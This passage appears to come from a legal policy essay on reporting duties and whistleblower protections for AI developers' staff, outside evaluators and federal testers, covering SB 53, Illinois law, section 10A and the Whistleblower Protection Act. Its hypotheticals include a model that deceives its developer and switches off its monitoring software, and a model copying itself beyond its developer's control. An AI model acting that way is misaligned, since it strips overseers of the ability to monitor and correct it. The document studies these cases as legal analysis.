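Davis argues against De George that whistleblowers often fail and can seldom know in advance that they will succeed. If a duty requires strong evidence of success, it no longer applies when the company is powerful and the authorities are weak. De George's defenders can reply that nobody has a duty to ruin her career for nothing, and that she may still speak if she chooses. This reply is persuasive about hopeless cases, but it supports the textbook's condition better than the stricter one of 1981. It also means that the law can affect the moral duty, because an engineer who could get her job back after a dismissal, and who can report to an agency with power to act, runs a smaller risk for a better chance of success.

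The requirement to exhaust internal channels is also too strict if managers ignore warnings or time is short. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. An engineer who expects a dangerous release on Friday cannot wait for the next board meeting. A more sensible rule would ask her to try only the internal steps that could still prevent the harm.

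Davis's view is too narrow because it bases the duty on the speaker's contribution rather than on the harm other people could suffer. A salesperson who comes across the same test records, but whose work has nothing to do with the false statement, has no duty based on complicity even if thousands of lives are at risk. Davis's defenders can reply that the salesperson may have another duty, such as the ordinary duty to prevent grave harm when she can do so with little sacrifice. That reply is fair, but it means that complicity explains only some duties to report. Davis gives the better account of the engineer's duty to expose the false statement, while De George's questions about evidence and likely success are more useful if the engineer wants to warn of the danger.

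### What developers must report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces both rules.

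From 2027, Illinois's AI law will apply the same 24-hour rule but allow only 72 hours for other incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore cannot wait until it is certain before reporting. In California, a developer that was still investigating could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident.

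Suppose an engineer learns from logs on Monday morning that a model deceived its developer in ordinary use and switched off the software that monitored it. If this materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer's Illinois report would be due on Thursday morning and its California report more than a week later. The engineer would have no deadline, because both laws put the duty on the developer, not on individual employees. Her knowledge could still matter, since courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. If she tells her manager in writing, the company will find it harder to claim it had not discovered the incident.

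Under both laws, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for late reports. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in both California and Illinois, but Illinois allows up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a civil penalty if they fail to.

LawAI points out that these duties mostly begin after someone has suffered harm. The main exception is deception by a model, which can count as an incident even if it injures nobody. Large frontier developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

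In the five-insider case, the failed test is not a critical safety incident, because the testers were trying to defeat the safeguards and nobody has used the model in an attack. But if the company is a large frontier developer and ran the test as a catastrophic-risk assessment under its published framework, it must summarise the result in the transparency report for the model's release. If it leaves the result out, the engineer could report the violation.

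An employee can also report an incident to the Office herself, because SB 53 opens the reporting mechanism to members of the public. The Office must review developers' reports, but it does not have to review reports from anyone else.

Selling to the government can create a further duty. Federal procurement rules require companies with larger contracts to tell the agency's inspector general about credible evidence of fraud and certain other crimes connected with the contract, or of False Claims Act violations. The government can bar a company from new contracts if a senior manager knowingly fails to make a timely disclosure. A $10 million sale could well be large enough for these rules to apply, so if the developer deceived the agency that bought its model, it might have to report its own conduct to the inspector general.

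### Employees of private companies

Private employees in the United States usually have no general legal duty to report their employer to the authorities. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities", but it does not make those employees responsible for reporting. LawAI describes SB 53 as placing the responsibility for disclosing catastrophic risks on a group of employees rather than on companies. That may be true in practice, but the law does not punish an employee who stays silent.

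Under 18 U.S.C. 4, a person who knows that someone has committed a federal felony commits a crime, called misprision, if she conceals the felony and does not report it to the authorities. An AI engineer who merely stays silent about a felony does not commit misprision, but one who deletes logs to hide it might. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, learned in 2016 that hackers had taken data on about 57 million users and drivers. He arranged for Uber to pay them $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of misprision and of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

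Some professions have their own reporting duties. SEC rules require a lawyer who represents a listed company to report evidence of a serious securities violation to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. A lawyer who gets no appropriate response must generally go to the board or one of its committees. The rules allow the lawyer to tell the SEC in some circumstances but do not require it.

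Many states require licensed engineers to notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life. Few AI engineers hold such a licence. Under the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, members should report signs of risks that could cause harm and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do not act. The code binds only members, and the worst penalty for breaking it is expulsion.

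An employment contract or company policy may also require staff to report problems internally, and the employer can dismiss someone who doesn't. But this is a duty to the company, and does not by itself oblige an engineer to call a regulator if her manager ignores her report.

### Federal employees

US federal employees have a wider duty. The ethics rules for the executive branch provide that they "shall disclose waste, fraud, abuse, and corruption to appropriate authorities" (5 C.F.R. 2635.101(b)(11)). This covers wrongdoing by people outside government as well as by officials, so an evaluator at CAISI who has evidence that a developer defrauded another agency must disclose it. Officials in Britain and the European Union have different duties.

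The US rule does not cover danger, which is its most important omission. Suppose a CAISI evaluator finds that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the developer has been honest about this. She has found no waste, fraud, abuse or corruption, so the rule does not require her to tell anyone. The Whistleblower Protection Act would still protect her if she reported a substantial and specific danger. Her job or her manager's instructions may require her to write up the result, but her report could then count as duty speech, which can affect her protection.

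The rule also does not mention gross mismanagement, or violations of law that involve no fraud, abuse or corruption. It sets no deadline and does not specify how strong the evidence must be or which authorities are appropriate. But it requires employees to disclose waste of any size, whereas the main provision of the Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of waste only if the waste is *gross*. An employee who reports a small amount of waste to her manager could therefore be doing her duty without that provision's protection. She would be safer going to the inspector general, because another part of the Act protects lawful disclosures to that office more generally.

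An employee who breaks the rule can face discipline, but the breach is not in itself a crime. Members of the public cannot sue her for it, because the ethics rules give them no enforceable rights.

In the five-insider case, the CAISI evaluator has good grounds to suspect fraud but cannot be sure, because the developer may have misled the public while telling the purchasing agency the truth. The prudent course is to take what she knows to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who can ask the agency what the developer told it. If she later seeks a reward for exposing the fraud, her duty to report may call into question whether she came forward voluntarily.

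### What financial auditors must do

Outside auditors of listed companies' accounts have had a legal duty to escalate illegal acts since 1995, when Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The duty begins when an auditor becomes aware of information suggesting that the company has, or may have, broken any law. The process then works as follows:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
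2. If an illegal act is likely, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and management's failure to remedy it would justify a qualified audit report or the auditor's resignation, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
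5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to give its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

Section 10A also protects auditors from private lawsuits over the findings in these reports. The SEC received only about 30 such reports in the first seven years, according to a 2003 review by the Government Accountability Office. This could mean that auditors overlooked wrongdoing or avoided reporting it, or that boards usually acted once they knew the auditor would otherwise have to go to the SEC.

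Section 10A is poorly suited to dangerous AI because the auditor's report reaches the SEC only if an illegal act materially affects the accounts. A lawful model that could help someone attack hospitals would not trigger such a report.

### What AI auditors must do

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements it checks, assess the developer's internal controls and sign the results. After receiving the auditor's report, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could threaten security.

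The auditor has no duty to alert the state. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements and prevent auditors from copying or removing documents. An auditor who discovers an urgent danger could therefore describe it fully in her report, but the state might not learn of it until the developer sends the redacted version.

The scope of the audit is also uncertain. In the engrossed text, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. Skadden describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. On the narrower reading, an auditor who finds that a developer hid a critical safety incident might not have to report this, unless the developer also broke a promise in its framework about how it would respond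 to incidents.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, the state will develop a process for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law does not require developers to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces text that requires these organisations to send the state a yearly report. The report covers their own methods, governance and funding, not the dangers they find.

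From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register before they offer or conduct covered AI audits. They must give the audited company a report and, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), keep supporting documents for at least ten years. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. The law does not require auditors to tell the state about misconduct by developers.

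Anthropic has proposed a much stronger duty in a draft federal bill it shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department. The listed risks are probably similar to those that would allow the department to ask a judge to halt a model. Those risks must be foreseeable and near-term, meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

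| | What the outsider must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | Illegal acts by a listed company | Management and the audit committee, then the board and, if the board does not notify it, the SEC | As soon as practicable inside the company; one business day for the auditor's report to the SEC |
| Illinois | Results of the yearly audit | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | 30 days for the developer |
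| SB 813 | The organisation's own methods, governance and funding | California's Government Operations Agency and legislature | Yearly |
| AB 1405 | Results of the audit | The audited company | None stated for reporting a danger |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent listed risk | The Commerce Department | 72 hours |

Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator who found the 30 failures in the five-insider case would probably not have to report them within 72 hours, because a failed test does not show that a disaster is imminent. The duty would apply much more clearly if a model had copied itself to servers outside the developer's control. The draft would leave many serious but less urgent findings to the developer's judgement.

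It is also an early, private draft that would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Congress could therefore end up replacing Illinois's yearly audit with a duty that applies less often but gets urgent information to the government sooner.

Voluntary arrangements do not fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to their systems. Lau and colleagues report that six companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is not legally binding. An evaluator's freedom to warn a regulator will depend largely on the contract she or her employer signs.

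### What protects outside evaluators

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out outside evaluators, partly because they are in California's Labor Code. The code's whistleblower rules protect employees, and most outside evaluators are not employees of the developer. Legislators could have made an exception, but they removed the wider protections in earlier drafts. LawAI notes that evaluation providers have no protection under SB 53 even when they take part in a government investigation.

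An evaluator who works for a testing firm still has some protection against retaliation by her employer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeals court held that California's general whistleblower law is not limited to wrongdoing by the employer, so it could protect an evaluator who reports the firm's client to an agency. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees, but only when they report the auditor's breaches of that law.

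None of this protects the testing firm from the developer. Suppose a firm earns 60% of its revenue from one developer, and one of its staff tells the Attorney General that the developer lied about a test. The firm cannot legally dismiss her for it, but the developer can decline to renew the contract, and all her colleagues may lose their jobs as a result. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the results, and California will expect the same of the organisations it designates. These rules protect the fee for the current audit but do not guarantee the auditor any work after it.

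A law could give evaluation firms their own claim against a developer that ends a contract because of a protected report. Developers would object that they must be able to replace a careless or expensive evaluator. A court could apply the contributing-factor test used in employment cases, which would let a developer try to prove that it would have changed firms anyway.

Auditors have less access to whistleblower rewards than most insiders do. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC cannot pay an award to someone who learned of a violation while auditing a company's accounts if making the report would be contrary to section 10A. This is meant to stop auditors from skipping the required internal steps in the hope of a payment. SEC rules also generally exclude people who work for firms hired to handle a company's compliance or investigate possible violations. They can become eligible if, for instance,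 they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to investors, or if 120 days have passed since they reported the information to the company's audit committee or chief legal officer.

How these rules apply to AI evaluators is unsettled. A red-teamer who attacks a model is probably not performing a compliance function, so she could be eligible for an award if her evidence showed that the developer had lied to investors. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its safety framework looks more like a compliance contractor and might have to wait 120 days. The exclusions concern money and do not make reporting unlawful.

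### For and against mandatory reporting

The first argument for a legal duty to report is that it counters the pressure to stay quiet. An evaluator who reports a client can look disloyal, but if the law requires the report, she can say that she had no choice. A duty also makes it harder for a developer to favor evaluators who keep quiet, because all evaluators would have to report the same findings. It also helps when several people know of a problem and each expects someone else to report it, as could easily happen among the five insiders.

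One argument against a duty to report is that it can produce too many reports. American banks must report suspicious transactions and risk fines if they miss one, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows with an economic model that excessive fines can lead banks to report so much that the reports lose their value to investigators.

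A broad duty to report AI test results could also cause an agency to miss real dangers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unusual test results signal a real danger and that an agency can investigate 40 reports. If evaluators voluntarily report 40 results, including 6 of the dangerous ones, the agency will investigate all 6. If a broad duty makes them report 500 results, including all 10 dangerous ones, an agency that picks 40 at random will investigate fewer than one dangerous result on average. A duty works better if the agency can quickly rank reports by seriousness, or if the law requires reports only of urgent dangers.

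A duty could also make developers less open. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and a developer that expected it to pass every alarming result to an enforcement agency might supply fewer unreleased models. This objection is weaker for Illinois's audits, because the law requires developers to give auditors the materials they need. If every employee had a duty to report, a developer could also blame a disaster on a junior tester who saw a warning sign and said nothing, even if her managers had ignored her before.

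These arguments favour putting the duty on developers and evaluation firms, which can afford lawyers and set up a process for deciding what to report. Anthropic's 72-hour rule is narrow enough to avoid most excessive reporting, but it would work better with a version of section 10A's escalation process for serious dangers that are not yet imminent. An evaluation firm could first warn the developer's board, then go to the government if the board did nothing within, say, ten days. The firm would also need protection from the developer, since a firm that loses its largest client after one report will be slower to make another.

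The agency that receives the reports must also be able to act on them. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. But LawAI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour.

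## Public evaluators inside United States agencies

The CAISSI evaluator in the five-insider case works for the federal government, so her protection comes mainly from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of dangers as well as violations. But the Act's value depends on two small agencies, the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, and in 2025 the president removed leaders of both.

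### What the Act covers

An AI evaluator is most likely to need the Act's protection for reports of gross mismanagement or danger. The Board defines gross mismanagement as conduct that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's ability to carry out its mission, so a bad decision alone does not qualify.

Courts decide whether a danger is substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. These factors come from the case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. The Interior Department dismissed her, and in 2011 the Board ordered it to reinstate her. An evaluator would have a fairly strong case if a developer planned to release a model next week with safeguards she had already broken, and a weaker one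 if she feared what the model's successor might do in two years.

The Board also held, in *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023), that the Act protects reports about wrongdoing outside government only if the government's own interests and good name are involved. The evaluator in the five-insider case should meet this condition because the developer sold its model to a federal agency. If the developer had sold only to the public, she could argue that the government is involved because it tests models to find such dangers, but the Board might not agree.

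The Act does not protect mere disagreement with policy. It excludes communications about an official's lawful discretionary decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that they show one of the listed wrongs. If CAISI's director spent the whole testing budget on cyberattacks and nothing on biological weapons, an evaluator who objected only because they thought this was foolish would not be protected.

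John White, an Air Force education official, lost a whistleblower case in 2004 after he criticised new standards for colleges that taught on military bases. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal employment cases, held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate whether the agency was wrong. This standard is hard for AI evaluators to meet because experts often disagree about what a test proves. An evaluator has a better chance if she can point to an error her managers cannot reasonably dispute, such as a bug that made the scoring software count failures as passes.

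### Posts outside the Act

The Act does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, which have separate and generally weaker whistleblower rules. An evaluator who moved from CAISI to the National Security Agency to run the same cyberattack tests would lose the Act's protection.

It also excludes posts that the government has exempted from competitive hiring because of their "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". For a long time this exclusion mainly affected political appointees. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which writes federal personnel rules, finalised a new category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff who influence policy, and expected it to include about 50,000 posts. Staff in these posts cannot appeal to the Board against dismissal, and their own agencies, rather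 than the Special Counsel, handle their complaints of retaliation.

The president decides which posts go into the category. An evaluator who only runs tests has a good argument that she doesn't make or advocate policy, but that argument is weaker for a team leader who drafts guidance for developers or advises the White House on whether a model is safe to release. CAISI's growing closeness to the White House could therefore affect its staff's legal protection as well as its independence.

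The timing of a transfer also matters, because the exclusion applies only if the post was classed as a policy post before the alleged retaliation. If an evaluator reported a suppressed finding in March, and her agency moved her post into the new category in April and dismissed her in May, the Act would probably not cover the dismissal. She could still argue that the move itself was retaliation, because she held a covered post when it happened.

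Two other groups have less protection than their colleagues. Staff who need a security clearance can lose their jobs if the agency revokes it, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Board has not been able to review the reasons for the revocation. These staff must instead use a separate procedure that runs through their own agency and inspectors general. Researchers on loan from universities may also have less protection, because the law on these loans treats a person on detail as a federal employee for the purposes of the Trade Secrets Act but not for those of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

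### Censorship of research

Congress strengthened the Act in 2012 with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act. Section 110 of the 2012 law protects employees who report censorship, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The results of a model evaluation count as technical information.

Section 110 protects an employee who discloses censorship only if the employee also reasonably believes that the censorship is causing or will cause a substantial and specific danger, an abuse of authority, a breach of the law, or gross waste or mismanagement. The section adds less than its definition suggests, because an employee who could show one of these wrongs would often have been protected without it. Its main benefit is that an agency cannot easily dismiss a dispute about altered data as a disagreement between scientists.

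Suppose CAISSI repeats the cyberattack test from the five-insider case and also records 30 failures in 100 runs. Whether the evaluator can report what happens next depends on what her managers do with the result:

- If the director orders her to write 3 failures instead of 30 in a report to the agency that bought the model, he is distorting the result. He is also probably breaking the federal law against knowingly false statements in government matters. She can report the order, and the Act also protects her if she refuses to obey it.
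- If the director holds back only this result because the developer complained, he may be abusing his authority. The Board's definition of abuse includes an arbitrary use of power that benefits "preferred other persons", and a favoured company could count.
- If the director postpones every publication for 90 days while security officials check the reports for information that could help attackers, she will struggle to show any listed wrong, especially if the purchasing agency still gets the results.
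- If the director changes "failed in 30 of 100 runs" to "showed some weaknesses", the case is harder to call. The new wording is vague but not false. She would have a stronger claim if the purchasing agency had asked for the failure rate and was about to rely on the answer.

An agency's written policy on scientific integrity could also help her, because the Board has sometimes treated internal standards as rules that an official can violate.

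### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign days after he became director of CAISSI. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, announced his resignation about three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times. The unit kept testing models and working with other agencies. The White House had also told it to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI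 company.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. In November, two former officials revealed the request for informal reporting to the White House, speaking anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

On these facts, most of what happened looks like lawful direction. A president can ordinarily choose who runs a unit inside the Commerce Department and ask its staff for briefings. The June halt suppressed technical information in the ordinary sense of "suppress", but it applied to assessments in general, officials tied it to an executive order, and other agencies could still learn the results. An evaluator who told Congress only that the halt was a mistake would probably be expressing a policy disagreement.

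Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained to the public. He may be right, but the Act does not protect a report merely because it exposes unwise secrecy. An evaluator would have a better case if she had evidence that officials were playing down findings to please technology companies, such as an email ordering staff to soften one company's results. She could probably report this as an abuse of authority.

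Congress could clarify the line between direction and censorship by requiring CAISI to publish its results. MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a statute that would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. The statute could also require CAISI to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days unless a named official certified a security reason for the delay. An employee could then report an unexplained delay as a violation of law without having to argue that it was dangerous.

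### When reporting is the job

An evaluator's most important warning will often be her ordinary test report, but for many years the Act mostly did not protect disclosures that employees made as part of their job.

In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), a conservation official had reported, as his job required, that farms were breaking their conservation plans. The Federal Circuit held that he had made no protected disclosure because he had only done his job. In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), an assistant inspector general had reported suspected wrongdoing to his superior, including some by the superior himself. The court held that telling a wrongdoer about his own conduct was not a disclosure, and that the Act did not protect reports employees made as part of their normal duties through normal channels.

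The result was perverse, because an employee could lose protection by following procedure. An evaluator who reported an alarming finding to her manager had no claim, but she might have had one if she had bypassed him.

In 2012 Congress amended the Act to protect reports even when employees make them to a supervisor or to the person who committed the wrong. It also protected reports made in the normal course of duties, but only if the employee could show that an official had acted in reprisal for them. In 2017 Congress limited this extra requirement, in 5 U.S.C. 2302(f)(2), to employees whose principal job function is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". In *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022), the Board confirmed that other employees face only the ordinary test, even when their reports are part of their job.

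The need to prove a retaliatory motive can decide a case. Suppose a manager reads an evaluator's report on 1 March and gives her a poor performance rating on 15 April. Under the ordinary test, his knowledge of the report and the short interval would be enough to show that the report contributed to the rating. An investigator covered by section 2302(f)(2) would also have to show that the manager meant to retaliate, perhaps through a hostile email or a sudden change in how he treated her. Congress therefore requires some federal investigators to prove more than the Supreme Court required of Trevor Murray in his case against UBS.

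Most AI evaluators should fall under the ordinary test. Someone who measures how often a model helps an attacker is investigating a product, and a model can fail a test without anyone having done wrong. The statute applies a different test only when wrongdoing is the principal subject of an employee's work and she discloses it regularly, so an agency may not succeed by arguing that an evaluator's job is to expose unsafe practices. An employee who audits developers' compliance with their legal duties is much closer to an inspector general's investigator.

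That distinction could matter more if Congress gives CAISI power to enforce safety rules. Its staff would then spend more time looking for violations, and some might have to meet the extra requirement just as their findings became more valuable. An agency could also rewrite job descriptions to emphasise investigation, though the Board would probably look at what the employees did.

The argument for the extra requirement is that an investigator produces critical reports every week, so almost any action by a manager will follow one of them. If timing alone were enough, agencies would have to justify routine personnel decisions with clear and convincing evidence. But a safety tester who writes frequent reports puts the same burden on agencies, and Congress accepted it in her case. Congress could require investigators to identify the particular report that angered the manager, without making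 them prove his motive. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill on duty speech in March 2026, so Congress has a chance to revisit the rule.

### What the First Amendment adds

The Constitution gives less protection than the Act does to what employees say as part of their jobs. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his superiors arguing that an affidavit used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He claimed that they then retaliated against him. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. It held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for that speech.

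An evaluator's test report is therefore outside the First Amendment's protection, even if it concerns a matter of great public importance. The dissenters objected that the public has a strong interest in hearing from officials who know their subject. The majority answered that government employers need control over work they have commissioned, and that whistleblower laws already protect staff. That protection depends on what the laws cover, and at the time they did not cover most speech that federal employees made as part of their jobs.

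The First Amendment can protect some speech that the Act does not. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court explained that speech does not lose protection merely because it concerns the employee's work. If a CAISI evaluator wrote an article in her own time arguing that the government should publish all its model tests, the Act would not protect her because the article expresses a policy opinion. A court could still treat the article as citizen speech and weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running an effective service. It would probably side with the agency if she revealed a developer's confidential data.

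She would also have trouble getting compensation. Since *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), federal employees generally cannot sue their managers for damages over this kind of violation and must use the civil service system instead.

### The AI tool at Veterans Affairs

In September 2026 the Federal Circuit decided a case about a federal employee who had tested an AI tool and reported that it did not work. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) brought him in as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technology specialist on a temporary government appointment, in October 2020 to help veterans get faster decisions on disability benefits.

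The VA was using an AI tool to classify claims. The agency said the tool cut decision times by three to five days and had saved $1.5 million in labour. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster* describes what appears to be the same tool and reports that it processed more than 400,000 claims without human intervention.

The fellow found that the tool was making wrong predictions, and he told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that, on average, the tool was slowing claims down by five days, and complicated ones by nine weeks. If his analysis was right, the VA's estimate of the tool's effect was off by eight to ten days per claim. In April he published a blog post about the problems, with the VA's approval.

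The VA then released a new version without changing the underlying classifier. The fellow took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. In July the VA withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July, although his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

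The Board dismissed his whistleblower appeal without deciding whether the VA had retaliated, because it thought he had not alleged enough for it to hear the case. The Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal, holding that his reports, if true, could show gross mismanagement. It noted that his reports were detailed and that the VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year. Returning an unmodified tool to use on live claims was plausibly so serious an error that reasonable people would not debate it.

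One judge added that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog, but observed that the agency seemed not to have responded to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. An agency that tries an AI tool and withdraws it when the data are bad has not mismanaged anything, but the fellow alleged that the VA had seen the data and relaunched the tool anyway.

More than five years after the fellow's removal, no tribunal has decided why he lost his job. He still has to prove that he reasonably believed the VA had grossly mismanaged the project, and that his reports contributed to his removal. The VA can then try to show that it would have ended his contract anyway, for example because the project was over.

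The case helps AI evaluators because it shows that test data about a government AI tool can support a claim of gross mismanagement. The fellow's reports were also very close to duty speech, since his job was to speed up claims processing and he reported that a tool was slowing it down. Under *Willis* and *Huffman*, the VA could have argued that his reports to his superiors were only part of his work.

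But the fellow could compare waiting times with and without the tool, so he measured harm that had already happened. A CAISI evaluator may lack such evidence, and managers could more easily dispute what a failed safeguard test means.

### From a complaint to a court

When a federal employee complains of retaliation, the Office of Special Counsel can negotiate with her agency and ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to order a remedy. It can also ask the Board to suspend a dismissal for 45 days while it investigates.

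If the Special Counsel does not obtain a remedy, the employee can bring an individual right of action before the Board. The Board will consider only the disclosures and acts of retaliation that she has raised with the Special Counsel. For example, an evaluator who complains to the Special Counsel about being punished for an email to her manager, but forgets to mention her later report to an inspector general, cannot simply add that report when she reaches the Board.

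An employee who brings a whistleblowing claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board must first make plausible allegations that, if true, would support it. Heelan's *MSPB Must Determine Jurisdiction Over IRA Claims On Face Of Complainant’s Allegations* describes an earlier Department of Veterans Affairs case in which the Federal Circuit held that the Board cannot use the agency's version of the evidence to dismiss a claim at this stage. This rule is especially useful to technical staff, because an agency with more experts could otherwise present a rival analysis of the data and have the case dismissed before the employee could question it.

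An administrative judge then hears the evidence. If the employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the judge considers how strong the agency's reasons were, how much motive its officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle. Either side can ask the members of the Board to review the decision. The employee can then appeal to the Federal Circuit or another federal appeals court.

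| Situation | Where to go | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation, including against a probationary employee | Office of Special Counsel | Three years |
| The Special Counsel has closed the case | The Board | About 60 days after notice |
| The Special Counsel has taken no decision after 120 days | The Board | None while the complaint remains open |
| Dismissal, demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days, for staff with full appeal rights | The Board directly, if the employee prefers | 30 days |
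| The Board has made a final decision | A federal appeals court | 60 days |

Probationary employees can allege retaliation before the Board after going to the Special Counsel, even though they usually cannot challenge an ordinary dismissal there. Angela Howard, a laboratory scientist at a military hospital's blood bank, brought such a claim after losing her job while on probation (Federal Circuit, 2025). This is important for CAISI, where many evaluators may be recent recruits.

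The Special Counsel runs a separate channel for reports of wrongdoing, which employees can use even if nobody has retaliated against them. If the office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it can require the head of the agency to investigate and report back. The Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower disclosure leads to improvements in VA refund process* (2026) describes a former manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who reported a backlog of potential refunds worth more than $110 million for over 970,000 veterans. The VA's investigation confirmed significant delays.

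This channel is less suitable when senior officials are suspected of the wrongdoing. If a CAISI evaluator reported that the White House had ordered staff to alter a finding, the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire, would be responsible for investigating.

### Who controls the enforcers

To keep both enforcement bodies independent, Congress allowed the president to remove the Special Counsel or a member of the Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, without giving any of these reasons. Dellinger sued, but dropped the case after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. For part of 2025 the acting Special Counsel was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US trade representative and a member of the president's cabinet.

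Trump also dismissed Cathy Harris, a member of the Board. A federal appeals court upheld her removal, and Smith (2026), in *Fired MSPB Member Urges Justices To Review Case*, reported in March that she had asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. While that decision stands, the president can remove a Board member for ruling against his administration.

Supporters of this power argue that the Constitution makes the president responsible for the executive branch, so he must be able to control the people who exercise its authority. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Eisenmann, Limon and Parks (2026) describe the Board as functionally the court of first review for federal employment disputes. Their description supports the case for independence, at least in retaliation cases. When the Board decides whether a manager punished an evaluator for an accurate report, it is finding facts rather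 than setting the administration's policy, and a member who can be dismissed over a finding is poorly placed to make it impartially.

Even an evaluator with a strong case could also wait years for a remedy from the Board. From early 2017 to March 2022, the Board had too few members to decide appeals, which left a backlog of about 3,800 cases. It lost its quorum again for part of 2025, and James Woodruff joined in October of that year. The Board's *MSPB FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a surge in appeals, particularly over job cuts and the dismissal of probationary staff, that placed substantial demands on its judges.

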